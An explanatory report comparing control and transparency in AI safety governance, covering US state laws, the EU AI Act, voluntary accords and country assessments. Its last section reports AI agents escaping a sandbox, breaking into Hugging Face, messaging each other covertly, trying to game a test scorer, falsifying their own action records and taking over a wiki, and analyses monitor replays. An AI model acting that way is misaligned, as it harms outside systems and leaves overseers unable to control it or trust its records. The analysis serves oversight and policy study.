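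The International AI Safety Report 2026 sorts mitigations by when they act. Zhang lists its four layers as training, deployment, monitoring after deployment, and societal resilience (society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it). This division would be more useful than a single control category for finding gaps in a developer's defences, because it shows at what stage an attack would meet each safeguard. It doesn't show which outsiders need to know about the safeguards, which the report leaves to governance.

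In the Singapore Consensus, control begins only once a system exists, so filtering dangerous material out of training data falls under development, even though this limits what a model can do. The report notes that others define its key terms differently and says that its own definitions apply only within the report. Transparency has no area of its own, partly because the report covers technical research and leaves out policy research. Tools for outside audits fall under risk assessment, and incident reporting falls under societal resilience.

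A 2025 guide to governing AI agents by Kraprayoon, Fayyaz and Williams reportedly separates control from visibility. Visibility resembles transparency, but it can include what a developer sees of its own agents, which counts as monitoring in this report.

Four of the five groupings in the table separate disclosure from technical limits, which is some evidence that the separation is useful. But the groupings are not independent, because the MIT team's 13 source documents include the framework by Campos and colleagues and an earlier International AI Safety Report, and the team gave significant weight to categories it found in its sources. The groupings differ much more in what they include under control.

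### How countries score on control and disclosure

The World Internet Conference published its assessment in November 2026. Most members of the writing group work at Chinese institutions, and one of the two co-leads is at the University of Cambridge. The group assessed 24 countries, including the United States, China, the United Kingdom and India, on 22 indicators, using public evidence up to 31 August 2026. Deployment control and information disclosure are separate indicators, so the results offer a rough test of whether countries can be strong on one and weak on the other.

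For each indicator, researchers answered a set of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the law requires developers to disclose their use of AI. They then assigned one of five tiers, from S at the top through A, B and C to D. They did not add up points. A country gets the highest tier whose conditions it meets in full, and the report treats S and A as signs of "relatively stable arrangements". The conditions for the two indicators are:

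| Tier | Deployment control | Information disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| S | Approval or filing rules, required safeguards, published descriptions of access controls, a way to suspend or withdraw systems, and an actual intervention since 2024 | Disclosure law, company reports, safety commitments, progress reports on them, official guidance, and supervision since 2024 |
| A | A way to suspend or withdraw systems and an actual intervention since 2024, plus either approval rules or required safeguards with published safety records | Disclosure law, plus company reports or commitments, plus official guidance or supervision |
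| B | Approval rules or required safeguards, plus a published description or record, or an actual intervention | Disclosure law, plus company reports, commitments or official guidance |
| C | At least one basic arrangement | At least one basic arrangement |
| D | Conditions for C not met | Conditions for C not met |
| Countries in S or A | 5 of 24 | 10 of 24 |

At least five countries therefore have stable arrangements for disclosure but not for deployment control, a difference that a single score for "AI safety" would not have shown.

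The size of the gap is harder to interpret, because the two indicators set different standards. To reach tier A for control, a country's authorities must have suspended, withdrawn or restricted a system since the start of 2024, so a country with strong powers that it had not yet needed would score badly. A country can reach tier A for disclosure with a law, some company reports and official guidance, even if no official has checked a disclosure.

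A third indicator, incident reporting, suggests that the evidence required affects the scores. It is a transparency measure, yet only 6 of the 24 countries reach S or A. Tier A requires official records showing that authorities received or handled real incidents. Both indicators that require evidence of action therefore have lower scores than the one that can be met without it. The assessment may show that countries find it easier to write rules than to apply them, as much as it shows that they prefer transparency to control.

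The indicators also mix the two categories. A company's published description of its access controls counts as evidence of control and is enough by itself to put the company's country in tier C. No country can reach tier S for control without one. A law that requires labels on AI-generated pictures can count towards disclosure, though such labels don't show what a frontier model can do. A "no" means only that the researchers found no evidence in the sources they searched, so countries that publish little may look less prepared than they are.

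### What the two headings leave out

The search for unknown risks comes before both control and transparency, because a developer can neither block nor report a danger that nobody has noticed. Campos and colleagues give the example of models that can take in very long documents. Developers had worried about dangerous knowledge that a model picks up in training, but these models can also get it from documents their users provide. Open-ended red teaming might reveal a change like this.

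Alignment also fits awkwardly under these headings. Refusal training counts as control, but training a model to have good aims does not. Someone could fill both headings with filters, monitors and reports without asking what aims the model has learned. The MIT team found a similar omission in its 13 documents, which rarely mentioned alignment. It highlighted this because it considers alignment fundamental to preventing catastrophe.

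Accountability determines whether anyone has to act on what monitoring or disclosure reveals. Campos and colleagues want a chief risk officer who advises and challenges the managers responsible for each risk but doesn't make their decisions. They also warn that employees at each level have an incentive to pass on good news, so senior managers may receive only a small part of the information they need. Neither heading covers this failure of communication inside the company. The Singapore Consensus notes that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods, and concludes that better methods are not enough without stronger incentives and accountability.

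Societal resilience reduces harm after other measures have failed, often through people who have nothing to do with the developer. For instance, a company that sells synthetic DNA can screen its orders, and a power company can repair software flaws faster. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* adds tools that detect AI-generated content and institutions that can respond to new threats to this list. Resilience matters most for models with published weights.

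The usual reply to such a list is that control and transparency are two ways of reducing risk and were never meant to cover everything. This is a fair defence of the distinction itself. A hospital can distinguish treating an infection from reporting it to the health authority without claiming to do nothing else.

The reply is less convincing when the headings are used to plan or judge a whole safety programme, because headings influence what gets attention. The 2025 edition of the Singapore Consensus had no separate area for societal resilience. The 2026 edition added one to emphasise the subject, after growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. This suggests that the topic was too easy to overlook without its own heading. Similarly, a regulator who graded developers only on control and transparency could give the same mark to two companies with equally good filters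 and reports, even if only one had looked for dangers that nobody had listed. The two headings are useful for asking how a particular measure works and how it might fail. A regulator checking a whole programme for gaps would do better with a longer list, such as MIT's 23 subcategories or the four components that Campos and colleagues describe.

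## Which of the two do laws and voluntary agreements require?

Frontier AI laws in the United States mainly require transparency. California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but none sets a minimum level of protection for a model. The European Union requires both control and transparency, although most of the information goes to regulators rather than the public. Voluntary agreements vary in what they require, and nobody can fine a company for breaking one.

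All three state laws require a large developer to follow its own safety framework. This duty is hard to classify as control or transparency because the state can enforce the safeguards the developer promises in its framework, but the developer decides which ones to include.

### California's vetoed bill, SB 1047

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 calculations and over $100 million of computing power to train. The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), sets out what developers would have had to do at each stage.

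Before training began, a developer would have had to protect the model against theft and tampering, including by sophisticated, well-resourced attackers. It would also have needed a way to promptly shut down the training run, the model and every copy or modified version under its control. And it would have had to write a safety and security protocol and make senior staff responsible for following it.

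Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause "critical harm" and take reasonable care to install safeguards. Critical harm included mass casualties from a biological weapon, or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. If an unreasonable risk of such harm remained, the developer could not have released the model or used it internally for anything except training, evaluation and legal compliance.

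The bill would also have placed a control duty on companies that rent out large computing clusters. They would have had to identify any customer buying enough computing power to train a covered model and be able to shut down the machines that customer was using.

SB 1047 is therefore the clearest example of a control law among these instruments, but it would also have required a lot of disclosure. The developer would have published redacted versions of its protocol and of the report from a yearly outside audit, and California's attorney general could have requested the full versions. A senior officer would have signed a yearly statement of compliance. The developer would also have had to record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, which would have addressed one of Vishwarupe and colleagues' complaints about system cards.

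The bill's main weakness as a control law was that it did not quantify "unreasonable risk". In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could have compared the developer's protocol with those of others with similarly powerful models. If safeguards were weak across the industry, this comparison would have helped a developer whose own safeguards were weak, although the bill barred courts from treating it as conclusive.

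### What SB 53 requires instead

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a group of experts on frontier AI policy. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, the group recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection as near-term priorities, and SB 53 was the legislature's attempt to put these into law. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin (2025) calls SB 53 the first frontier AI safety legislation in the country and describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of it.

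The act keeps the threshold of 10^26 calculations but drops the cost condition, according to its text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Most of its duties fall on "large frontier developers", meaning those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The table compares what the two texts require of a developer.

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
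|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Be able to stop training and all copies it controls | No specific duty |
| Safeguards | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a framework and follow it |
| Release | Forbidden if an unreasonable risk remains | Allowed with a published report |
| Internal use | Forbidden on the same condition, apart from training and testing | Confidential risk summaries, normally every three months |
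| Outside audit | Every year, with a redacted report for the public | None, but the framework must cover the use of outside assessors |
| Incident reports | To the attorney general within 72 hours | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days |
| Largest civil penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing power used for training, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |

A framework under SB 53 must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risk that a model used internally will evade oversight. The developer must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. When it releases a model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and how much outsiders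 took part, which it can do in a system card.

Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, wants to release its hacking model without identity checks. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have asked a court to stop the release by arguing that it posed an unreasonable risk. Under SB 53, whether the release is legal depends on what Larkfield has promised in its framework. If it has promised identity checks for a model this capable, releasing the model without them breaks the law and risks a fine of up to $1 million. If it has promised only that managers will consider such checks, it can release the model once it has published its report. Larkfield could also delete a firm promise shortly before the release and justify the change up to 30 days later, so customers might be using the model before outsiders could read why the promise was removed.

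The act does make such a change harder to hide. Larkfield may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework, though it has a defence if a statement was reasonable and made in good faith. It may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It normally has to describe and justify each redaction, and it must keep the redacted text for five years.

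### What counts as an incident in California

SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" as any of four events:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.
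- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to undermine controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

Deception by a model is the only critical safety incident that developers must report before anyone has been harmed. They must report the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident only if someone is injured, however capable the model is. A break-in at another company, such as the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, does not automatically count as an incident either.

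SB 1047 would have required developers to report more near misses. It covered events that "demonstrably" increased the risk of critical harm, including theft of the weights, a critical failure of safeguards, and a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. Developers would have had 72 hours to report after learning of an event or learning enough to reasonably believe it had happened. SB 53 allows 15 days, which gives developers more time to find the cause but leaves officials less time to warn others. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, SB 53 shortens the deadline to 24 hours and requires the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

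Employees can report problems that don't meet the definition of an incident. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they reasonably believe that the company has broken the act or poses a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. They may report to the attorney general or a federal authority. Large developers must also offer these staff an anonymous internal channel and update them every month on any investigation. Employees whose jobs don't involve these risks have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

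### Internal use and the first year of SB 53

SB 53 requires a large developer to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. By default, the developer must do this every three months, close to the 90-day interval Charnock and colleagues propose, but it may choose another reasonable schedule. Unlike their proposal, the act does not list questions the developer must answer in the summary. It also sets no standard for the assessment, so a short summary of a superficial assessment might satisfy the act.

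Under the act, only officials who need to know can see the summaries, and the summaries, incident reports and employee reports are exempt from California's public records law. These reporting duties are still transparency measures, but only a few officials can use the information. The act gives the office no power to order a safeguard or stop a model after reading a summary.

Confidentiality also limits what the public could learn from the law's first year. The office's first report on incidents is not due until 1 January 2027, and it will contain only anonymous, aggregated information. Readers will be able to see whether developers report any incidents, but not which company an incident involved or whether that company's safeguards improved.

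The penalties changed as much as the duties. Under SB 1047, a developer that spent $1 billion on computing power to train a model could have faced a civil penalty of $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a later one. These penalties would have applied only if the violation caused harm or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The attorney general would have had to seek another remedy, such as a court order, if a document was only late. SB 53 allows a fine for a missing document even if nobody was harmed, but $1 million is at most 0.2% of yearly revenue for any company large enough to face it. Smaller frontier developers must also publish basic model information and report incidents, but the act's civil penalties apply only to large ones.

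### New York's RAISE Act before and after amendment

New York also moved a single law from control towards disclosure. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) summarizes this version as prohibiting deployments that posed risks of critical harm. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* adds that developers had to implement appropriate safeguards against unreasonable risk.

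The original act also required a safety and security protocol. According to the New York State Senate's bill page, the protocol had to specify reasonable protections that, if they worked, would appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm. California's SB 53 has no equivalent, since it only requires developers to describe their approach. For transparency, the original act required developers to publish a redacted protocol, send it to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division, and keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests.

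When Hochul signed the act, she criticised "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" in a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She made her signature conditional on an agreement with lawmakers to change it, and signed the new version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

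The amendment, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeals the original article and replaces it with one that follows SB 53 closely, in places word for word. It drops the deployment ban and the general duty to install safeguards. The original maximum penalties were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment cut both by 90%. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

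The new text weakened some provisions but broadened the definition of catastrophic risk. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), the earlier version would have required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities and those activities to be a "substantial factor" in it. The model now only has to "materially contribute" to the harm, so the definition covers cases in which a criminal contributed more than the model did.

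New York also requires more than California in several respects. A large developer must describe "in detail" how it handles the ten subjects in its framework. It must report an incident within 72 hours to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. It must also send that office summaries of risk from internal use every three months, unless the office agrees to a different schedule. However, the amended act has no whistleblower section of its own.

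One provision of the amended act resembles a licence, but it helps the state identify the companies it regulates and does not work as a safeguard. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it files a disclosure statement and pays its share of the office's costs. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people, but not the safety of its models. The office cannot refuse a company because its safeguards are poor, and the penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

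The office may also write rules. The act expressly allows it to consider more reporting and publication, such as what developers should disclose after an incident, but does not mention minimum safeguards. A separate New York bill would restore a control duty by requiring the office to set minimum standards for frameworks in order to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk. LegiList's *S 10456* (2026) shows that the bill has been in committee since May 2026.

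### Illinois SB 315 and its audits

Illinois became the third state with such a law on 6 July 2026, and the first to require independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The framework and release reports the law requires resemble California's, and its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents resembles New York's. Incident reports go to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general.

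Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor must be competent and must employ or contract people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. An ownership stake would clearly break the rule on financial interests, but it is less clear whether a joint business group, like the one that Anthropic and Accenture run, would break it.

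The auditor can see all the materials it reasonably needs, including the unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls in detail. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. A developer that never has an audit done faces the same fines as for other violations, up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

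Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as part of a shift from transparency to verification. That description fits the developer's claims about compliance, which an outsider will now check against internal documents, but the audit does not have to establish that a model is safe. If Larkfield promises weak filters in its framework and installs them, the auditor can find full compliance. The audit requirement is most useful when a company has made strong promises and doesn't keep them.

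State officials may also learn less from an audit than the auditor does. The Illinois act gives the agency and the attorney general access to the report "with redactions", whereas SB 1047 would have let California's attorney general read the whole report. Another section of the Illinois act exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from public records requests, so its drafters apparently expected officials to have some, but the act does not clearly entitle officials to demand one.

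Illinois also tries to keep its audit requirement if Congress passes a federal law. A developer may follow a federal standard instead of the state act only if that standard requires substantially equivalent independent audits. California and New York allow a federal substitute for incident reporting without that condition.

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has separate articles on transparency and on safety for general-purpose models. Article 53 requires providers to give regulators technical documentation on request, give information to companies that build products on the model, and publish a summary of the training content. Article 55 applies to models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes when training used more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the threshold in the US state laws. Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and mitigate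 systemic risks, protect the models with adequate cybersecurity, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises such models.

The words "mitigate" and "adequate" make Article 55 a control duty. A provider with poor safeguards does not meet that duty by describing them honestly. Under Article 93, the European Commission can ask a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Since August 2026, it has also had the power under Article 101 to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

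The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show compliance by other means. The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The transparency chapter is mostly a form about the model's design, training and use. The provider keeps the form ready for the AI Office and gives part of it to companies that use the model, but doesn't have to publish it.

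Most of the reporting that matters for catastrophic risk falls under the safety and security chapter, although its title doesn't mention transparency. The chapter commits companies to send the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model explaining why they consider its risks acceptable. It also includes control commitments, such as deciding in advance which risks are acceptable, proceeding only if a model meets that standard, and securing the weights.

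Its deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the harm. A company has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harms, such as lasting damage to someone's health. The five-day category includes theft of a model's weights and a model copying its own weights out, even if nobody is injured. European regulators should therefore hear about some events that SB 53 does not require a company to report in California.

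The public receives much less information. The Code commits companies to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and lets them remove sensitive information. The public summary that the act requires covers training content. It mainly helps copyright holders and doesn't show whether a model could help someone attack a power grid.

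### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The state laws turned part of an earlier voluntary promise into a legal duty. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain how they would stay below them, and publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

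The companies also promised to be open with the public about how they did this, unless disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. They promised to share more detail with trusted parties, including governments. No official could penalise a company that broke these promises, and each company chose its own thresholds.

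California's legislature later found that major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. It gave this as a reason for SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their frameworks but does not make the voluntary promise to withhold a model whose risks are too high compulsory.

### The White House Accord and Executive Order 14409

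President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that the accord is voluntary. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. They did not agree to publish the auditors' results, and there is no legal penalty for breaking the accord.

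"Internal controls" is an accounting term for procedures that make people follow a company's rules, such as requiring a second signature on a large payment. Applied to AI, it could cover both a rule that two managers must approve a training run, which would limit what the company does with a model, and a record-keeping rule that sets no such limit. How much control the accord produces therefore depends on the procedures each company adopts, and without published results, outsiders may be unable to compare them.

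Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order that De Mooy describes, gives the government up to 30 days' access to models before release. Officials assess the models under an unpublished framework, so the public can't know what officials test for or what results would worry them.

An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot by itself create a fine for private companies. The government has stronger powers under other laws, as its export control order against Anthropic showed. The access order does not set a level of protection that a model must reach.

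### Where each instrument falls

The table sorts the instruments by whether they require developers to limit or secure their models to some standard, beyond describing how they do so, and by whether they require safety information to reach the public. Confidential reports don't count toward the second requirement, because if they did, every instrument would meet it. For the voluntary agreements, "duties" means promises.

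| | Public disclosure | No public disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Control duties | SB 1047 (vetoed); original RAISE Act (replaced); EU AI Act with its Code; Seoul commitments (voluntary) | White House Accord (voluntary) |
| No control duties | SB 53; amended RAISE Act; Illinois SB 315 | Executive Order 14409 |

The placement of the three state laws is the most debatable, because each requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. Counting an enforceable promise as a control duty would move all three up a row and leave the bottom left cell empty. They are in the bottom row here because developers write these frameworks and can weaken them. In practice, a state could enforce a framework that forbids release above a certain level of risk almost like a ban, but it could enforce little in a framework full of vague intentions.

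The Seoul commitments also relied on thresholds that companies set for themselves, but they are in the top row because the companies promised to stop if they could not keep risks below those thresholds. A large developer can comply with SB 53 without making that promise. However, the commitments were weaker than SB 53 in that no attorney general could sue a company for breaking them.

The EU's placement is uncertain because of its disclosure rules. The AI Act alone would put it in the right-hand column, because the Act does not require providers to publish their safety assessments. The Code moves it to the left-hand column by requiring publication, but only from companies that signed the safety chapter, and only when publication is necessary to deal with the risk. The EU is therefore much closer to the right-hand column than SB 1047, which would have required a published protocol and audit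 report in every case.

The White House Accord is in the top row on the assumption that at least some of the internal controls will restrict how companies train or use their models. If those controls turn out to cover only record-keeping and lines of responsibility, the accord belongs beside the executive order. The order's position can also mislead, because the order informs officials, who may persuade a developer to fix a serious flaw before release.

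## What did the AI agent incidents of 2026 show about each category?

In 2026, AI agents at several companies left their test environments or acted on outside systems without permission. In the most serious case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July after containment failed and staff did not act on an early alert. That was mainly a failure of control. In another case, OpenAI knew that its agents had taken over an outside website but did not tell the public, which was mainly a failure of transparency.

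### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never intended to release. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) explains that the company had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do without them. The company relied on a sandbox to keep the agents off the internet. The agents got out, attacked Hugging Face to try to pass the test, ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

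In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, Booth (2026) says the breach was serious but had limited immediate consequences, and that similar behaviour inside a hospital or power grid could have been much worse.

The table lists the events in order. Most of the dates come from OpenAI's technical report. The date Hugging Face cut the agents off comes from Dubach, a blogger who summarises Hugging Face's own timeline.

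| Date in 2026 | What happened | Type of fault |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training reach the internet without permission. An internal team sees some of this, but the company does not recognise what it means | Control |
| 27 June | A security monitor raises an alert about an ExploitGym run. On-call staff advise that nobody needs to stop it | Control |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashes a shared internal service. Staff find that agents had taken administrator-level control of it, and take it offline | Control |
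| 6 July | OpenAI reports the flaw to JFrog, which makes the software | None |
| 7–8 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests, and agents reach the internet again | Control |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which cuts off their access on 13 July | Control |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing whose AI was responsible | None |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate. It connects its agents with the attack and informs Hugging Face | Control, because detection came late |
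| 21 July | OpenAI publicly admits that its models were responsible | None |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full account, including the signs that staff had seen in May and June | Transparency, because outsiders learned of those signs late |

OpenAI had tested the sandbox and believed it was sound. It also had programs that inspected models' chains of thought, which it used on many training runs and most internal coding work. But it did not use them on these evaluations, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI had therefore removed some safeguards from its most dangerous test without adding the monitoring it used elsewhere.

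The failure to stop the run after the 27 June alert is harder to blame on missing technology. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using an internal service to leave each other messages and reach other parts of the network. They let the run continue, and two weeks later agents broke into Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists the alert among several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

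Information also failed to reach the right people inside OpenAI. The company told JFrog on 6 July about the flaw in JFrog's software, but the leaders handling the incident did not know that agents had been using that software to communicate. This was internal, so it counts as a failure of control.

The test made the breach more likely. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had solved before July, and some of those were impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident. OpenAI has since begun rewarding models for recognising a broken task and stopping, which is alignment training rather than control.

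### Who told whom

OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach quickly after discovering it on 20 July. It informed Hugging Face the same day and the public on 21 July, though The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that this was five days after Hugging Face's announcement. Hugging Face had by then reported the intrusion to the police. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face did not know which model was behind it.

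Most of that delay came from poor detection. OpenAI did not yet suspect its own agents on 17 July, when it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data.

Hugging Face's openness then helped OpenAI work out what had happened. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Hugging Face had also seen the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. However, OpenAI's monitoring raised the alert that started its inquiry, so the announcement helped to explain the activity but did not reveal it.

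OpenAI was slower to disclose the earlier warnings. It described the training incidents at a security conference on 5 August and published a fuller account three weeks later. In that account, it disclosed that on 26 May, in unrelated research, agents had used other people's exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected with the July attack. But if OpenAI had recognised the problem and told Hugging Face at once, Hugging Face would have had more than six weeks to prepare for agents that behaved this way.

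### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation, to investigate the agents' behaviour. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports what they learned from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' message board.

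About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task and took part anyway, while some refused.

The investigators also differed from OpenAI on the agents' motive. OpenAI's account, published the same day, calls the search for solutions online a primary driver of the incident. METR found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. They could already produce the answers but wrongly believed that the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's account also describes this belief but gives it less weight. Hiding the answers better would not have removed the motive that METR describes.

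METR also found that agents tried to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained some successful falsification, all of it small in scale. Such tampering can weaken both control and transparency, which rely on these records.

OpenAI limited the investigation to 26 June through 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The investigators did not examine the earlier incidents in training, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems, or the company's investigation and planned repairs. Outsiders therefore have only OpenAI's account of the decision to let the June run continue. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also notes the date limits.

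OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where noted in its report. METR used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI and relied on "often-unreliable" AI agents to read much of the material.

METR also acknowledged, unusually, that it had worried harsh treatment might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. It says this worry affected some judgement calls in drafting and editing, but it stands by its conclusions. On the other hand, OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but twice invited the investigators back, once to give them more complete transcripts after they complained of gaps.

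### Replaying the incident

In August, OpenAI estimated that its existing monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. The replay mentioned earlier tested a larger system, which OpenAI described on 29 October in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). In that replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the breach. OpenAI believes this warning would have given its staff time to intervene well before the models could reach external services, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

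A replay is good evidence that the agents' activity contained signs a monitor could detect, so it supports OpenAI's admission that the gap in coverage mattered. If the new system had missed the activity even with hindsight, OpenAI would have learned that running it on every evaluation was not enough. A developer can also replay the same records after each change to check that the monitor has not become worse.

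But the replay tested only the alarm, not how staff would respond to it. In the September incident described earlier, OpenAI took about two and a half hours from alert to shutdown. A response that fast would have stopped the July agents more than 27 hours before the breach. If staff had instead responded as they did to the 27 June alert, an earlier warning would have made no difference.

Hindsight also makes the test easier. OpenAI says that during its investigation it improved its monitor's ability to find the kinds of behaviour that had occurred in the incident. The monitor's success on that incident is therefore weak evidence that it would catch a different one. Even without such tuning, one success is weak evidence of reliability, because a monitor that caught only half of all incidents would pass a single replay half the time. To be 95% confident that a monitor catches at least 95% of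 incidents, a developer would need to see it catch 59 out of 59, and those 59 would have to resemble future incidents.

A replay of harmful activity also can't measure false alarms, which only show up when the monitor runs on ordinary work. Recorded agents can't react to being monitored, either. The July agents tampered with transcripts because they expected the scorer to read them, so agents that expected a security monitor might also have behaved differently.

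OpenAI uses other tests that address some of these problems, including simulated attacks and audits of current activity. Its system also sends a random 5% of the activity that the first layer passes as harmless to a more careful reviewer, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face*. This sampling can reveal new kinds of misbehaviour. Diario TI adds that nobody has published an independent validation of the replay. An outsider could provide one by choosing the records, fixing the version of the monitor beforehand and mixing harmful activity with ordinary work.

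The live alert in September is more convincing than the replay because OpenAI did not know in advance what the model would do. But it is a single case, reported by OpenAI itself.

### The wiki incident

In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over DSEwiki, a disused German website for software developers. OpenAI officials knew and chose not to disclose it, Reuters found in an investigation described in The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. The public learned of it in early September from outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective, who found about 17,000 posts on a site that had received around 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The researchers rebuilt deleted pages from the site's edit history, so they did not need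 OpenAI's records.

Control failed here too, since the agents wrote to a website without authorisation. Unlike in the Hugging Face breach, better monitoring would not have helped the public learn of the incident sooner, because OpenAI already had the information.

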